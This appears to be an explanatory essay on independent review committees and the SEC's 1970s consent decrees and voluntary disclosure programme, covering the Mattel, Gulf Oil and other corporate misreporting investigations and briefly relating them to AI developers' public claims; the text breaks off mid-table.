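# Independent review committees with public reports as a way of disclosing corporate misreporting

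## How an independent review committee discloses misreporting

An independent review committee investigates whether a company has misreported its affairs and then publishes its findings. It is a small group, usually made up of company directors who had no part in the suspected conduct. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces disclosure rules for companies that sell securities to the public, made these committees common in the 1970s, when its settlements often called for a "special review committee". Companies in the US and elsewhere have since set them up without a court order. These committees are now relevant to AI developers too, because AI developers publish claims about their computing power and safety spending that outsiders have little means of checking.

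Misreporting is hard to see from outside because the people who know about it are often the people who did it. The SEC's *Questionable and Illegal Corporate Payments and Practices* (1976), a report to the US Senate on bribes and secret political contributions, described the same pattern in almost every case. Employees had entered millions of dollars falsely in the books, often with the knowledge of top managers. The outside auditors, outside lawyers and outside directors (board members with no management job) often knew nothing, because they were checking the company against records that insiders had falsified.

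A regulator can investigate companies itself, but it can't investigate all of them. The SEC brought 348 enforcement actions in the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, the fewest since 1991, according to The Straits Times' *US SEC enforcement activity plunges two years into Trump administration* (2026). Only 235 were stand-alone cases, and Legal 500's *SEC Enforcement 2026 Year In Review* (2026) puts the share against public companies and their subsidiaries at under 7 percent, or about sixteen cases at most. The agency received some 26,000 whistleblower tips of all kinds that year. The low number of cases is partly due to policy, and the SEC's enforcement director says he is comfortable with his staffing. But even in 2023, the busiest of the last five years, the agency brought only 501 stand-alone actions against defendants of all kinds.

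In the 1970s, SEC enforcement officials saw outside directors as "private securities commissioners" who could stretch the agency's limited resources, according to interviews quoted in *The SEC and Court-Appointed Directors*, a note in the Washington University Law Quarterly. A review committee applies that idea to a single suspicion of misreporting.

### From suspicion to agreement

A review may begin with a regulator's complaint, a whistleblower, or a discovery by the company itself. In the US, some of the warning signs appear on Form 8-K, a public filing that reports an important event between a company's quarterly and annual reports, usually within four business days. The SEC's guide for investors, *How to Read an 8-K*, lists two that relate directly to misreporting. A company must report the departure of its auditor, including any warning that the auditor could no longer rely on what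 managers told it. It must also report that investors should stop relying on earlier accounts because they contain an error.

In the 1970s model, the process began when the SEC sued a company and the company chose not to fight. The two sides negotiated a consent decree, a court order that a defendant accepts, usually without admitting or denying the allegations. The company avoided the cost and publicity of a trial and, more importantly, any findings of fact that shareholders could use to sue it for damages. The SEC saved time and money, and the judge scrutinized its terms less closely. The SEC reported that thirteen of the fourteen companies that had settled this way by May 1976 had to set up a special review committee. *The SEC and Court-Appointed Directors* recounts that a 1974 decree against the toymaker Mattel, over misstatements to investors, worked slightly differently. It required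 a majority of independent directors, and the new directors appointed a special counsel to investigate.

The SEC has mostly had to bargain with companies to get independent directors appointed, using the threat of a trial as leverage. When companies fought the SEC in court, judges were reluctant to rearrange their boards. *The SEC and Court-Appointed Directors* gives the example of Falstaff Brewing, where the court found that the company had broken securities law and that its audit committee existed in name only, but still refused to order the appointment of independent directors.

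For more than fifty years, the SEC made settling defendants promise not to deny its allegations in public. It dropped that condition on May 18, 2026, though it still generally doesn't ask for admissions (Newsfile, *SEC Rescinds Policy Regarding Denials of Settlements in Enforcement Actions*, 2026). A company can now settle and announce at the same time that it doesn't believe it broke the law (The National Law Review, *SEC Rescinds No-Deny Policy, Allowing Settling Parties to Dispute Allegations*, 2026). This arguably makes a committee's report more valuable, because a consent decree normally contains no findings of fact, and without a report the public may have only an allegation and a denial to go on.

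### The committee at work

*Osterneck v. E. T. Barwick Industries, Inc* (Murphy, 1979), a ruling by a federal judge in Georgia, reprints one of these agreements. The SEC had accused Barwick of issuing false accounts from 1968 to 1976. The agreement's clauses show how the arrangement works.

Barwick's board had thirty business days to appoint the committee. Its members had to be directors who had never belonged to management, or outsiders with no ties to the company, and the SEC had to approve them. The committee then had ten days to appoint a special counsel, a lawyer who would conduct the inquiry, and the SEC had to approve that choice too.

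Some decrees went further and made the special counsel answerable to the SEC and the court but not to the board. *The SEC and Court-Appointed Directors* objects that such a person starts to look like an SEC agent inside a private company, and that shareholders, not regulators, should decide who holds power there. This objection is fair for a permanent post but seems weaker for a single investigation, especially one into whether managers deceived those shareholders.

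A committee's mandate is the written statement of which questions, periods and business units it must examine. Barwick's mandate was broad, covering everything in the SEC's complaint and "all other relevant matters". The committee also had to consider whether any present or former director or officer owed the company money. An honest committee with a narrow mandate can answer its assigned question correctly and still miss misreporting, because the misreporting may be in a division it did not examine.

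The committee depended on the court's order for access. The order required the company, its officers and its employees to cooperate fully, to hand over whatever the committee or its counsel requested, and to preserve the relevant records for five years. Under the agreement, documents covered by legal privilege, the rule that keeps a client's communications with a lawyer confidential, stayed privileged after the committee had seen them. But the agreement gave the committee no subpoena power of its own, and several people refused to be interviewed. The committee named them in its report, so readers at least knew whose accounts were missing.

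In the same ruling, Murphy ordered the special counsel to give their notes and interview records to shareholders who were suing Barwick, despite the lawyers' claim of privilege. He reasoned that the lawyers had been working as investigators, since about 212 of the report's 220-odd pages reviewed the suspect practices and its only legal recommendation was that the company consider seeking redress. The lawyers warned that companies would stop investigating themselves, and witnesses would stop talking, if such notes could come out later. Murphy considered this a strong concern but not decisive here, because everyone involved had known from the start that the report would go to the SEC and the shareholders. He distinguished an earlier case in which a company had chosen to hire a law firm and an appeals court had kept the firm's papers confidential. This is one trial court's decision on facts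 that the judge himself called unique, but it suggests that outsiders may be able to test the evidence behind a court-ordered report, while a company that investigates itself voluntarily may be able to keep everything but the conclusions private.

The committee had 120 days from the court's judgment to finish investigating and another 30 to write its report, unless the SEC allowed longer. It took much longer, and the report is dated September 28, 1977, more than eleven months after the SEC cleared the special counsel. A supplement followed in December. The report went first to the board, where only directors the committee had found uninvolved could act on it. According to the SEC, recommendations in such reports covered repayment, discipline or lawsuits against individual managers, and changes to company structure and policy, and some companies did get money back.

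### Publication and the fallback

Barwick then had thirty days to make the report public. It had to file the report with the SEC and the court, attach it to a Form 8-K, correct nine years of annual reports and mail a statement to shareholders. The statement could be shorter than the report but had to contain the "material" information on the matters in the court's order.

Materiality is the legal test for whether a company must disclose a fact. *How to Read an 8-K* describes information as material if there is a "substantial likelihood" that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The SEC acknowledged in 1976 that it had no litmus test for materiality. It treated a questionable or illegal payment as material if the payment was significant or supported a significant amount of business. A company might have to disclose even a trivial payment if managers had hidden it from the board,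 because investors could learn something from it about the people running the company.

In ordinary reporting, managers are the first to judge what is material, and they may have something to hide. When a committee's whole report is published, managers no longer make that judgment, at least for the subjects within the committee's mandate. The SEC described the reports it received as generally "detailed and graphic", and few companies would choose to report on themselves that way.

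The last element is the fallback remedy, a measure fixed in advance that takes effect, or that someone can seek, if the committee is obstructed or its report is inadequate. In Barwick's case, if the company did not carry out the terms on the report to the SEC's "full satisfaction", the agency could ask the court for appropriate further relief, and the court kept jurisdiction for that purpose. Mondo Visione's *SEC Obtains Federal Court Order to Protect Shareholders* describes a later order that put the special committee of the newspaper publisher Hollinger International under court protection, with a monitor on standby.

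A right to go back to court helps only to the extent that the regulator is willing to use it. Newsfile reported that when the SEC gave up its ban on public denials, it acknowledged that it knew of no case it had tried to reopen because a defendant had broken the promise not to deny the allegations publicly. The comparison is limited, because breaking that promise is much less serious than botching an investigation. But it does suggest that a fallback is weaker when a busy agency has to decide to use it than when it starts automatically.

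### How it differs from audits, monitors and litigation committees

In a routine audit, the auditor tests whether a company's accounts follow accounting rules and relies considerably on what managers say. An auditor's loss of trust in management is therefore a warning sign that the company has to disclose. A review committee instead starts by suspecting that managers' statements may be false.

A regulator has stronger investigative powers than a review committee, since the SEC can compel testimony by subpoena, but the public may hear nothing about its investigation for a long time. In May 1976 the SEC had about 25 formal investigations under way and could not discuss the facts of any of them. If such an investigation ends in a settlement, the public usually learns what was alleged but gets no tested account of what happened.

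A review committee reconstructs what has already happened, while a monitor checks whether a company is obeying an order or keeping its promises from now on. Murphy relied on this difference when he contrasted Barwick's special counsel with a lawyer at another company whose job was to report to the SEC on its compliance with an injunction.

The special litigation committee is the easiest to confuse with a review committee, because it too consists of uninvolved directors who investigate alleged misconduct. However, it does so to decide whether the company should sue, typically after a shareholder has brought a derivative suit on the company's behalf, often against its own directors. *Conflicts of Interest* (Lipton, 1976), a law firm's memo to clients, describes how a committee at Exxon considered about $59 million in allegedly illegal political contributions abroad and decided against suing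 the officers and directors involved. The court refused to second-guess that decision, provided the members were truly disinterested and had real authority to decide. Lipton recommended such committees as an effective defence against shareholder suits. A special litigation committee can do careful work and still tell the public very little. In a law review article on these committees, Seebach discusses, among other legal questions, whether they must publish their reports at all.

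### Five questions for any committee

The SEC has its own way of judging a company's investigation of itself. The SEC's *Benefits of Cooperation With the Division of Enforcement* describes the Seaboard Report, a framework for deciding how much leniency a cooperative company deserves. By the summary of the law firm Willkie, the agency asks whether the review had an appropriate scope and objective oversight, whether the company retained outside counsel, and whether the SEC promptly got the results. Those are sensible things for a prosecutor to ask. Shareholders and the public also need to know what they themselves will get to read, and what happens if the review goes wrong. That gives five questions:

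1. Who chose the investigators? Formal independence isn't enough if the members owe their seats to the people under suspicion. The test that courts apply to litigation committees works here too: Financier Worldwide's *Special litigation committees* phrases it as whether each member could investigate this particular defendant "without pulling punches".

2. What could they compel? Company files and current staff are the easy part. Former employees, banks, suppliers and auditors may hold the evidence that contradicts the files, and a company can't simply order them to talk.

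3. What did they have to find out? This covers the periods and business units in the mandate, and also whether the committee could ask what senior managers knew. An inquiry limited to the size of an accounting error may never reach the question of who caused it.

4. How much did the public see? A company can publish a full report, a redacted one (with some information removed), a summary, or a bare statement that the committee found nothing wrong. The bare statement is the hardest to evaluate, because a thorough investigation and a superficial one can produce exactly the same sentence.

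5. What followed if the work was poor? Under a consent decree the regulator can return to court. A company that appoints its own committee may face no set consequence at all, unless someone outside it later turns up the facts that the committee missed.

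## Mattel and Gulf Oil, 1974–1976: committees ordered by a court

### Mattel settles twice

In February 1973 the toymaker Mattel released two contradictory statements about its finances. According to *Handler v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (Tang, 1979), an appeals court ruling on the case, the SEC began a preliminary inquiry, met company officials that June and opened a formal investigation seven months later. On August 5, 1974 the SEC sued Mattel over false press releases and quarterly reports about the fiscal year that ended in February 1973. Mattel settled the same day.

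This first settlement required Mattel to add two directors with no previous ties to the company and create two board committees, each with a majority of such outsiders, but it did not call for any investigation. One committee would check the accounts and Mattel's SEC filings, and the other would review lawsuits, settlements and conflicts of interest. *Handler v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (Whelan, 1977), the trial court's ruling in the same dispute, explains that the court also kept the power to order further measures if the public or investors needed them.

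New evidence made the settlement out of date within about a month. Mattel had been investigating the events behind the lawsuit, and in September 1974 its representatives gave the SEC findings suggesting that the company's financial statements for fiscal 1971 and 1972 had also been false. Mattel's board approved the disclosure, and the directors who did so included Elliot and Ruth Handler, the married couple who had co-founded the company and been among its senior officers in those years.

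When Mattel made this disclosure, it was already under an injunction against filing false reports, had promised to give SEC staff the information they reasonably asked for, and was about to seat directors whom the SEC had to find satisfactory. The evidence might well have come out anyway, although the SEC described the disclosure as voluntary in a 1977 brief to the appeals court.

On October 2, 1974, the SEC went back to court and alleged that Mattel's deception had been more serious and more widespread than the original complaint described. The court amended the judgment, again with Mattel's consent, and the Handlers again voted in favor. The directors accepted the new terms partly to avoid the disruption to the business that a receiver, an outsider who takes control of a company on a court's behalf, might have caused.

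The new terms were much tougher. They gave outside directors a majority of the board and let them choose a special counsel, subject to approval by the SEC and the court. The counsel would hire a special auditor to examine the accounts. The people under suspicion therefore could not choose their investigator, even though the Handlers were still on the board when it agreed to the plan.

The special counsel could also sue Mattel's officials or anyone else on the company's behalf if the new directors approved. If he and the directors disagreed, he could ask the court to decide. Mattel couldn't drop or settle an important claim without giving the SEC notice and an explanation. Once the reports were finished, the company had to correct its earlier filings.

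The court in Washington then transferred the case to California, near Mattel's headquarters, so that a local judge could supervise it. Judge Francis Whelan entered a third version of the judgment on November 26, 1974. It was nearly identical to the second, but he expressly kept the power to issue further orders, particularly on whether he needed to approve the special counsel and settle the counsel's disputes with the board.

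### The special counsel's investigation

Mattel appointed seven new directors, most of them suggested by the company, by the outside directors it had already appointed or by a recruitment firm. They chose Seth Hufstedler, a Los Angeles lawyer who had been president of the California Bar Association. Hufstedler chose the accounting firm Price Waterhouse as special auditor.

Price Waterhouse was less independent than it looks, because Mattel had already hired the firm as its regular auditor, which gave it a reason to keep Mattel satisfied. It was probably not checking its own work on the suspect years, since Mattel's former auditor, Arthur Andersen, later agreed to pay $900,000 to settle claims arising from the affair. An auditor with no other business from Mattel would still have been a safer choice.

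The court's order left the form of the investigation, the audit and the reports largely undefined, so Hufstedler and Price Waterhouse wrote their own guidelines after talking to Mattel and the SEC. They would investigate practices that might have broken securities law and report on them publicly, examine how past and present managers were connected, and advise the independent directors on whether to act against anyone. They also looked into matters that the SEC had not raised but that they thought needed explaining. This freedom was valuable because the case had already grown beyond the original complaint, which covered only one of the three suspect years.

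Hufstedler had access to Mattel's records, some information held by its outside lawyers, and the SEC's investigative files on the company. He asked the SEC's staff for their views but refused to open his own files to them, or to anyone else, before he had filed his report. The SEC continued its own investigation during this time.

Hufstedler could not force anyone to talk. The court ordered Mattel's officers and directors to cooperate, but preserved their constitutional rights and any legal privilege. Hufstedler told witnesses that their testimony was voluntary and that they could bring a lawyer or refuse to answer. The Handlers and Seymour Rosenberg, Mattel's former finance chief, all came with lawyers and answered his questions. But in February 1975, Mattel's former director of accounting asked the court to block the disclosure of some information he considered privileged.

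The investigation took nine or ten months. Before filing, Hufstedler gave drafts to the SEC's staff and to lawyers for the Handlers and Rosenberg. This gave the people he was about to criticize a chance to correct mistakes, but also to lobby. The day before the filing, the Handlers' lawyers asked him to have the report sealed, and he refused on the grounds that this would go against the purpose of the decree. The reports became public when he filed them with the court on November 3, 1975. Mattel issued a press release about the findings, attached the reports to a Form 8-K and offered copies to anyone who asked.

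By then the case covered three fiscal years of false or misleading accounts and announcements, 1971 to 1973. The SEC wrote in its brief that fraud had "permeated" Mattel's operations for several years. Hufstedler and Price Waterhouse described the practices that had produced the false accounts, but mostly identified those responsible by job descriptions such as "senior management executives" or "accounting management". The SEC's staff had urged Hufstedler to link particular people to particular acts, but he decided not to. However, at the start of his report he named the Handlers and Rosenberg as people he had advised Mattel to pursue, so readers could draw their own conclusions.

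Hufstedler also cautioned that his conclusions "should not be treated as factual findings" of the kind a court might make after a trial. He had often had to weigh conflicting evidence, and the people he linked to the irregularities had not seen all the evidence or been able to question the witnesses against them. A reader could reasonably take the report as strong evidence of what had happened to the accounts, but weaker evidence of who was to blame.

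### The Handlers' challenge

The SEC passed the report and its own files to federal prosecutors, and a grand jury began to consider whether to charge the Handlers and Rosenberg. On January 7, 1977, fourteen months after the report came out, the three sued. They asked the court to declare the special counsel's appointment invalid, remove the reports from its files and stop the government from using anything Hufstedler had learned.

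The Handlers made a serious constitutional argument that a federal court can't take part in investigating people and reporting on them, because Article III of the US Constitution gives federal courts the job of deciding cases. They also argued that the SEC had unlawfully handed its powers to a private lawyer, and that Hufstedler's methods had denied them due process, the fair procedure that the government owes people before it harms them. They had never been able to cross-examine anyone, and they now faced possible criminal charges.

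Whelan rejected the suit in March 1977. He had entered the disputed decree himself, which may be one reason to give the appeals court's decision more weight. He found nothing improper in requiring a report to the court, especially when the parties had agreed to it, and compared it to ordering a trademark infringer to prove that they have surrendered the tools used to infringe. Nobody had forced the plaintiffs to speak, since they could have invoked their Fifth Amendment right against self-incrimination or asked for the proceedings to be sealed. He also rejected the claim that the SEC had abdicated its role, because he thought an agency could take evidence from private people, as tax and drug investigators regularly do.

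He also said that these plaintiffs in particular couldn't complain, because they no longer had any connection with Mattel and the Handlers had voted for the decree as directors. He added that the suit was premature, because the plaintiffs could ask the criminal court to exclude the evidence if a grand jury indicted them.

The appeals court agreed with the result in December 1979 but on narrower grounds. Tang held that federal courts have broad powers to design remedies for breaches of securities law, and that they had appointed special counsel and receivers before. Mattel had agreed to a special counsel and chosen Hufstedler itself, which made the work a "self-initiated corporate investigation" that the court merely supervised. Tang also saw a practical benefit for both sides, since the company would face less federal interference and the SEC could use its limited staff elsewhere.

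Tang decided the rest of the case based on the plaintiffs' delay. They had not objected when the court entered the decree or when Hufstedler interviewed them, and had waited until long after the report became public, when a court probably couldn't have undone any harm. Tang therefore did not decide whether Hufstedler's methods had violated anyone's rights, though he described Hufstedler as scrupulous in protecting them. He also left open whether a special counsel may publicly identify individuals as wrongdoers.

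The ruling is therefore a good precedent only for committees that a company accepts in a settlement. It does not establish that a court can impose an investigator on a company that refuses, or that an executive who objects promptly would lose. Tang's description of the work as essentially private is also in tension with Murphy's ruling on Barwick earlier in 1979, which ordered investigators to hand over their notes partly because they were working under a court order and not by the company's free choice. The two can be reconciled because they concern different legal questions, but a company could not safely assume that its committee would count as private for every purpose.

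### Gulf Oil's secret fund

Gulf Oil's misreporting concerned secret payments. In 1973 the Watergate special prosecutor's work led to charges against several companies for illegal gifts to American politicians. The SEC then looked at how companies had hidden such gifts and found false bookkeeping and secret funds, some of which had also paid foreign officials. In March 1975 it sued Gulf and Claude C. Wild Jr., the company's Washington lobbyist. Gulf settled and agreed to a special review committee.

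John McCloy, a lawyer and former president of the World Bank, chaired the committee. He had no ties to Gulf, but the other two members, Nathan Pearson and Beverley Matthews, were outside directors of the company. The committee hired outside lawyers and accountants and filed its findings with the court on December 30, 1975. *Report of the Special Review Committee of the Board of Directors* (McCloy, Pearson and Matthews, 1975) is 361 pages long.

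The committee found, according to the SEC's 1976 summary, that Gulf sent about $500,000 a year to a subsidiary in the Bahamas, which disguised the money in its books as operating expenses. Every few weeks, about $25,000 in cash came back to the United States and went into an off-the-books fund. Over the years the subsidiary laundered roughly $10 million for use in the US and abroad.

The committee found that about $5.4 million had returned to the US from abroad between 1960 and 1972 for political contributions, gifts and related expenses. It also found about $6.9 million in political contributions in seven foreign countries between 1960 and 1973. Some of those countries allowed such contributions, but others apparently did not. The two sums add up to $12.3 million, the figure the press reported.

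The committee could not establish where more than $4 million of the money that came back to the US had gone. That was about three quarters of the returned money and about a third of the whole $12.3 million. The investigators also followed leads in about eleven foreign countries without result. Cash payments leave few records, and some of these were fifteen years old when the committee began work. Where it could trace a contribution, the committee named the recipient and described the circumstances. Its report therefore gave a convincing account of how Gulf had deceived its shareholders, but was much less complete about who had benefited.

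The committee also concluded that certain former top officials knew about the payments, and that some people still in management should have known. The second finding was weaker, but it was enough to cause trouble for managers who denied involvement. Gulf's chairman, Bob Dorsey, had said several times that he had nothing to do with the fund, and had indicated that he would stay on.

The board met two weeks after the filing. The Chicago Tribune (1976) reported that the private meeting began on Monday afternoon, January 12, and that Tuesday's session ran from 9 a.m. into early Wednesday, with the McCloy report as the main topic. Dorsey resigned, and Jerry McAfee, the head of Gulf's Canadian company, replaced him. Two other senior executives also left. The report was probably decisive, given Dorsey's earlier plans and the board's agenda. The directors would have found it hard to ignore a document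 already in the court's files.

The change in Gulf's leadership was incomplete. Gulf removed Herbert Manning as corporate secretary but gave him another position in the legal department, and a director whom the committee had found to be involved left the board by not standing for re-election. The committee was satisfied that the illegal activities had effectively ended, citing a written ban on illegal contributions, tighter control of bank accounts, approval by senior managers for large consulting contracts, and annual written statements from certain executives and employees. Gulf had made all of these changes itself, and the committee could not yet know how well they would work.

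Gulf faced new accusations within eighteen months. TIME's *Darkening Storm over Gulf* (1977) reported that the company had taken part in a cartel to fix uranium prices, with McAfee's knowledge, and that prosecutors had charged two Gulf executives with bribing a tax agent who audited the company. The bribery charges were not proof of guilt, and the committee's findings on political payments could be correct even if both allegations were true. But replacing a company's leaders after one kind of misconduct evidently does not guarantee good behavior in other areas.

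### Six reports of very different quality

Gulf's committee was one of thirteen that the SEC had obtained by May 10, 1976 in its cases over secret payments. Mattel's case was separate because it concerned ordinary accounts. Six reports were complete by that date, and the SEC summarized them for the Senate under common headings, so they can be compared.

| Company | Who investigated | Date of report | What remained unknown to the public |
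|---|---|---|---|
| American Ship Building | Two outside directors and an independent chairman | April 1975 | Whether the company had made any payments abroad |
| Ashland Oil | Outside directors, with new lawyers and accountants | June 1975 | The purpose of $162,500 in transactions with little or no paperwork |
| Northrop | Outside directors on the executive committee | July 1975 | What foreign agents had done for a significant part of $30 million |
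| Phillips Petroleum | A law firm with a partner on Phillips's board | September 1975 | Whether the company had paid foreign officials |
| 3M | A retired justice of the Minnesota Supreme Court | November 1975 | The country and the manager behind a $52,000 payment |
| Gulf Oil | Two outside directors and an independent chairman | December 1975 | Who had received more than $4 million |

The investigators' independence varied considerably. 3M used a retired judge, while Phillips used a law firm with a partner on the board that had failed to notice the secret fund. That connection would worry most outsiders today, but the firm still reported that successive chief executives had controlled the fund, which had received more than $2.8 million through false bookkeeping.

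Ashland's committee reported only about six weeks after the court's judgment, yet it discovered a cash fund in an officer's safe at headquarters, through which more than $800,000 had passed in seven years. It found that the chairman and other senior executives had helped to run the fund. The committee's task was perhaps easier than Gulf's because the cash was in one place and the people who handled it were still around.

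The more serious problem is that a report may not address a question at all. In its summary, the SEC repeatedly notes that the American Ship Building and Phillips reports did not indicate whether the company had made a particular type of payment. 3M's investigator, by contrast, stated that he had looked for other domestic payments and foreign political contributions and had found none. If a committee doesn't mention payments to foreign officials, a shareholder can't tell whether it found none or never looked. A mandate can easily prevent this by requiring the committee to report a result for every question, even when it found no problem.

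Even a careful committee could miss payments. Northrop's directors hired independent accountants, examined nineteen suspicious arrangements and established that the company had paid at least $454,400 to foreign officials. They also reported that Northrop's chairman had given falsified documents to federal investigators. After their report, Northrop disclosed that a subsidiary had paid about $861,301 more, possibly illegally, to people in several countries between 1969 and 1975. That is almost twice the amount the committee had linked to foreign officials, although it is not clear how much of the subsidiary's money went to officials. Northrop said the subsidiary's managing director had made the payments without the parent company's knowledge. If so, an investigation that began with headquarters and its agents would have had trouble finding them.

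Publishing a report also didn't oblige the board to follow it. Ashland's directors banned secret funds and most political contributions, as their committee had recommended. But they took no action on its proposals for controlling consultants, where the committee had been unable to confirm what happened to $30,000. Company insiders held ten of the board's seventeen seats at the time. Because the report was public, shareholders could at least see which recommendations the directors had not adopted.

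### Where the reports had to go

Like Barwick's agreement, the standard decrees contained two clauses that gave the reports much of their force. One required the company to file its report with the court and on Form 8-K, and the other let the SEC seek further relief if it found the report unsatisfactory.

Once the report was filed with the court, managers could not withdraw it, shorten it or replace it with a summary after seeing how investors reacted. Filing it on Form 8-K put the same text where shareholders and journalists already looked for news about the company. It also made tampering riskier, because a doctored report could itself have been a false filing, and these companies were under injunctions against breaking securities law again.

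The Handlers' lawsuit showed why it was useful to file the reports in two places. Whelan refused to remove the Mattel reports from the court's files, but he ordered the clerk to seal them until further notice and gave no reason. The order covered only the court's copies, and as the SEC pointed out in its brief, anyone could still get the reports from the agency's public files or from Mattel. If the decree had required filing only with the court, a single order would have taken the findings out of public view. The Gulf report has also survived in both forms, and university libraries hold the court's version and the version filed with the SEC, *Current report re Report of the Special Review Committee*.

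### Names that stayed secret

The published reports did not always name the people involved. In 1975 the head of a foreign subsidiary of 3M paid a customs official $52,000 to escape penalties for allegedly evading customs payments. 3M's investigator reported the payment and its amount but did not name the country, the subsidiary or the manager. 3M had argued that disclosure could endanger its investment, lead a foreign government to seize its property or bring costly harassment. The investigator also noted that the subsidiary accounted for less than 1 percent of the group's sales and profits.

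The risk behind this argument was real, even though companies that have paid bribes always have reasons to keep quiet. The SEC mentioned a major oil company whose payments in one country had been used to justify seizing its property in another. 3M's shareholders would have borne such a loss, and they still learned that a manager had paid an official, how much he had paid, and that 3M had made him sign notes promising to repay it. A report written for investors can reasonably leave out facts that other people badly need, and the citizens of the unnamed country learned nothing that would help them hold the official to account.

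The amounts were far larger at the aircraft maker Lockheed. The SEC alleged that the company had secretly paid foreign officials at least $25 million to win and keep government contracts, and had hidden the payments behind false accounting entries. It also alleged that Lockheed had paid consultants and agents more than $200 million without adequate records to show that they had done any work. The SEC's published summary of the complaint gave the totals and the methods but named no country or official. No committee had reported on Lockheed by May 1976, so readers of the summary had only the SEC's unproven allegations.

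Withholding a name because a subsidiary is tiny would be much harder to justify here. With $25 million at stake, investors would want to judge which governments might cancel contracts, and they can't do that without knowing the countries. A committee could perhaps publish the country and the contract but give the individual's name only to the court and the regulator. This would not remove the risk of retaliation, but it would give investors most of the information they need.

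### Did the SEC ever go back to court?

Mattel is the clearest case in which the SEC returned to court for more relief. In two months the remedy grew from two outside directors to an outside majority on the board, with a special counsel and a special auditor. The SEC acted because the company had brought it new evidence, not because a committee had done poor work, and Mattel consented to everything. The case therefore shows how much the court's general power to order more relief could achieve, but it did not test the clause on unsatisfactory reports.

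The SEC's summaries of the six reports don't mention the agency applying to a court over any of them, although two gave it possible grounds. Northrop's subsidiary had paid out about $129,000 of its $861,301 after the court's judgment against the parent company, and the committee had missed all of it. The SEC may have accepted Northrop's explanation that headquarters didn't know, or given the company credit for coming forward. American Ship Building's committee called for the company's principal officer to repay $42,325.17 in bonuses that employees had passed on to politicians, but it proposed no policy changes to prevent a recurrence, which the SEC noted in its summary. If the agency was satisfied with that report, its standard was fairly low.

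## The SEC's voluntary disclosure programme, 1975–1977: companies that investigated themselves

By May 1976 the SEC had obtained thirteen court-ordered review committees, but it suspected that many more companies had paid bribes or kept secret funds. It could not sue all of the more than 9,000 companies that filed reports with it, so from 1975 it encouraged companies to investigate themselves and publish what they found, without a lawsuit. It designed this voluntary disclosure programme for payments to foreign officials, but some companies also used it to report domestic payments.

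### The four steps

The SEC described the program in its 1976 report to the Senate. A company that thought it might have a problem had to take four steps promptly:

1. Investigate the payments in depth, using people who had taken no part in them. If practicable, the investigators should answer to a committee of uninvolved directors who were not company officers. The committee then gave the full board a report listing, as far as possible, each payment's amount, purpose, recipient, country and circumstances.
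2. Adopt a policy. The board normally declared that the payments had stopped and banned false or inadequate records.
3. Consider telling the public something before the investigation ended, usually on Form 8-K.
4. File a final report of the material facts, generally also on Form 8-K.

Companies had to investigate the previous five years, the period covered by the financial statements in their annual reports. They also had to go further back if older events looked like part of a continuing scheme or related to important contracts still in force. A five-year investigation would have missed most of Gulf's scheme.

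Companies in the programme also had to let the SEC's enforcement staff see the committee's report and the documents it was based on. In return, the SEC was less likely to sue them, though it did not promise immunity. It passed apparent violations of other US laws to the agencies responsible for them.

These terms were looser than those for the court-ordered committees. A company could do without a committee if it found one impracticable, and its regular auditor normally helped with the investigation, even though that auditor might have missed the payments earlier.

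The public, including shareholders, also got much less detail than the board and the SEC's staff. Except in egregious cases, the SEC generally accepted what it called "generic" disclosure. A company could state the amount, duration and purpose of the payments, how it had made them and what part managers had played, without naming the recipients. The SEC might insist on the names of senior managers who had stolen company funds or encouraged false bookkeeping. The company was again the first to judge which facts were material.

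### What about a hundred companies disclosed

About a hundred companies had disclosed something by the spring of 1976, counting the six whose court-ordered committees had reported. The SEC told Congress in a letter of May 21, 1976, that about sixty of them had consulted its staff about what to publish. The staff took twenty-five of these cases to the five-member Commission that heads the agency. The Commission gave no view in eight cases because enforcement action was possible. In the other seventeen, it told fourteen companies that they had to disclose and three that they did not.

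The Commission was fairly strict in the few cases it decided. About forty companies published whatever they thought appropriate without asking the staff. Many companies added that their disclosure was not an admission that the facts were material.

The SEC analyzed 89 of the voluntary filings for the Senate. Fifty companies reported payments to foreign officials. Twenty-seven reported foreign sales commissions, and the SEC assumed that many of these had also ended up with officials. Twenty reported political contributions in the US. Forty admitted that at least one member of management had known about, approved or taken part in the questionable activities.

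The filings varied widely in quality. Some companies only restated a policy against bribery or announced that they were investigating. In many filings, the descriptions and records were too sparse for a reader to identify or verify what the payments had been for. The SEC warned that it did not vouch for the truth of the information in its tables, since its enforcement staff was still investigating many of the companies.

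Four companies were unusually frank and said they would continue certain payments. Santa Fe International, for example, said it would go on paying minor foreign officials to settle tax and customs claims if it had no reasonable alternative and its president approved. Investors could learn more from such statements than from a vague promise of good conduct.

The SEC believed that without the programme it could not have obtained as many disclosures, even with four times the staff. This seems plausible, because by then it had brought only fourteen lawsuits over such payments. But the lawsuits probably made the programme work, since a company deciding whether to come forward could see what had happened to Gulf. Several hundred companies eventually disclosed payments totalling more than $300 million.

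### The dispute over eight cases

On May 20, 1976, the SEC received *SEC voluntary compliance program on corporate disclosure*, a study by the staff of the House Subcommittee on Oversight and Investigations. The staff had examined eight cases in which the SEC had considered what a company should disclose. They found "serious shortcomings" in the disclosures and recommended that the SEC corroborate everything companies published, check that the payments had stopped, and ask Congress for the money to do so.

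Roderick Hills, the SEC's chairman, replied the next day in a fifteen-page letter to John Moss, the subcommittee's chairman. He objected that the staff had picked eight of the hardest cases and ignored the rest of the program. Reasonable people could disagree about materiality, he wrote, and the commissioners themselves had disagreed to some degree in nearly all eight. He also said that the SEC had no indication that the disclosures were inadequate, and that few companies would risk hiding major abuses from enforcement staff who could inspect their files.

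Hills considered full verification impossible because the SEC would have to duplicate the work of lawyers and accountants at more than 9,000 companies. Gulf's review alone had reportedly cost over $3 million. He preferred to rely on the integrity of outside auditors, lawyers and independent review committees.

Hills was right that eight hard cases can't show how often a programme fails. His figure of 9,000 companies was much less convincing, because only about a hundred had made the disclosures in dispute. Checking a finished investigation should cost less than conducting one, and the SEC could have verified a random sample. It did follow up some cases, but Hills didn't say how many and published no results.

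His confidence in independent committees was also premature. Even Northrop's court-ordered committee had failed to find some payments, and the voluntary program did not always require a committee.

### Company C

Hills illustrated the SEC's reasoning with a manufacturer he called Company C, which had annual sales of over $3 billion. In 1973, after the Watergate prosecutor's revelations, its managers told the company's own treasurer to look for illegal political contributions. He found only small contributions, made in a country where they were legal.

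The company later asked its internal and outside auditors to look for any suspicious payment above $500. This wider search found that foreign subsidiaries had made the following payments:

| What happened | Approximate amount |
|---|---|
| Local inspectors or auditors threatened large fines on three occasions | $8,000 |
| Officers with drawn pistols arrested a plant official over alleged customs violations | $18,000 |
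| Government purchasing staff in five countries insisted on payments | $337,000 |
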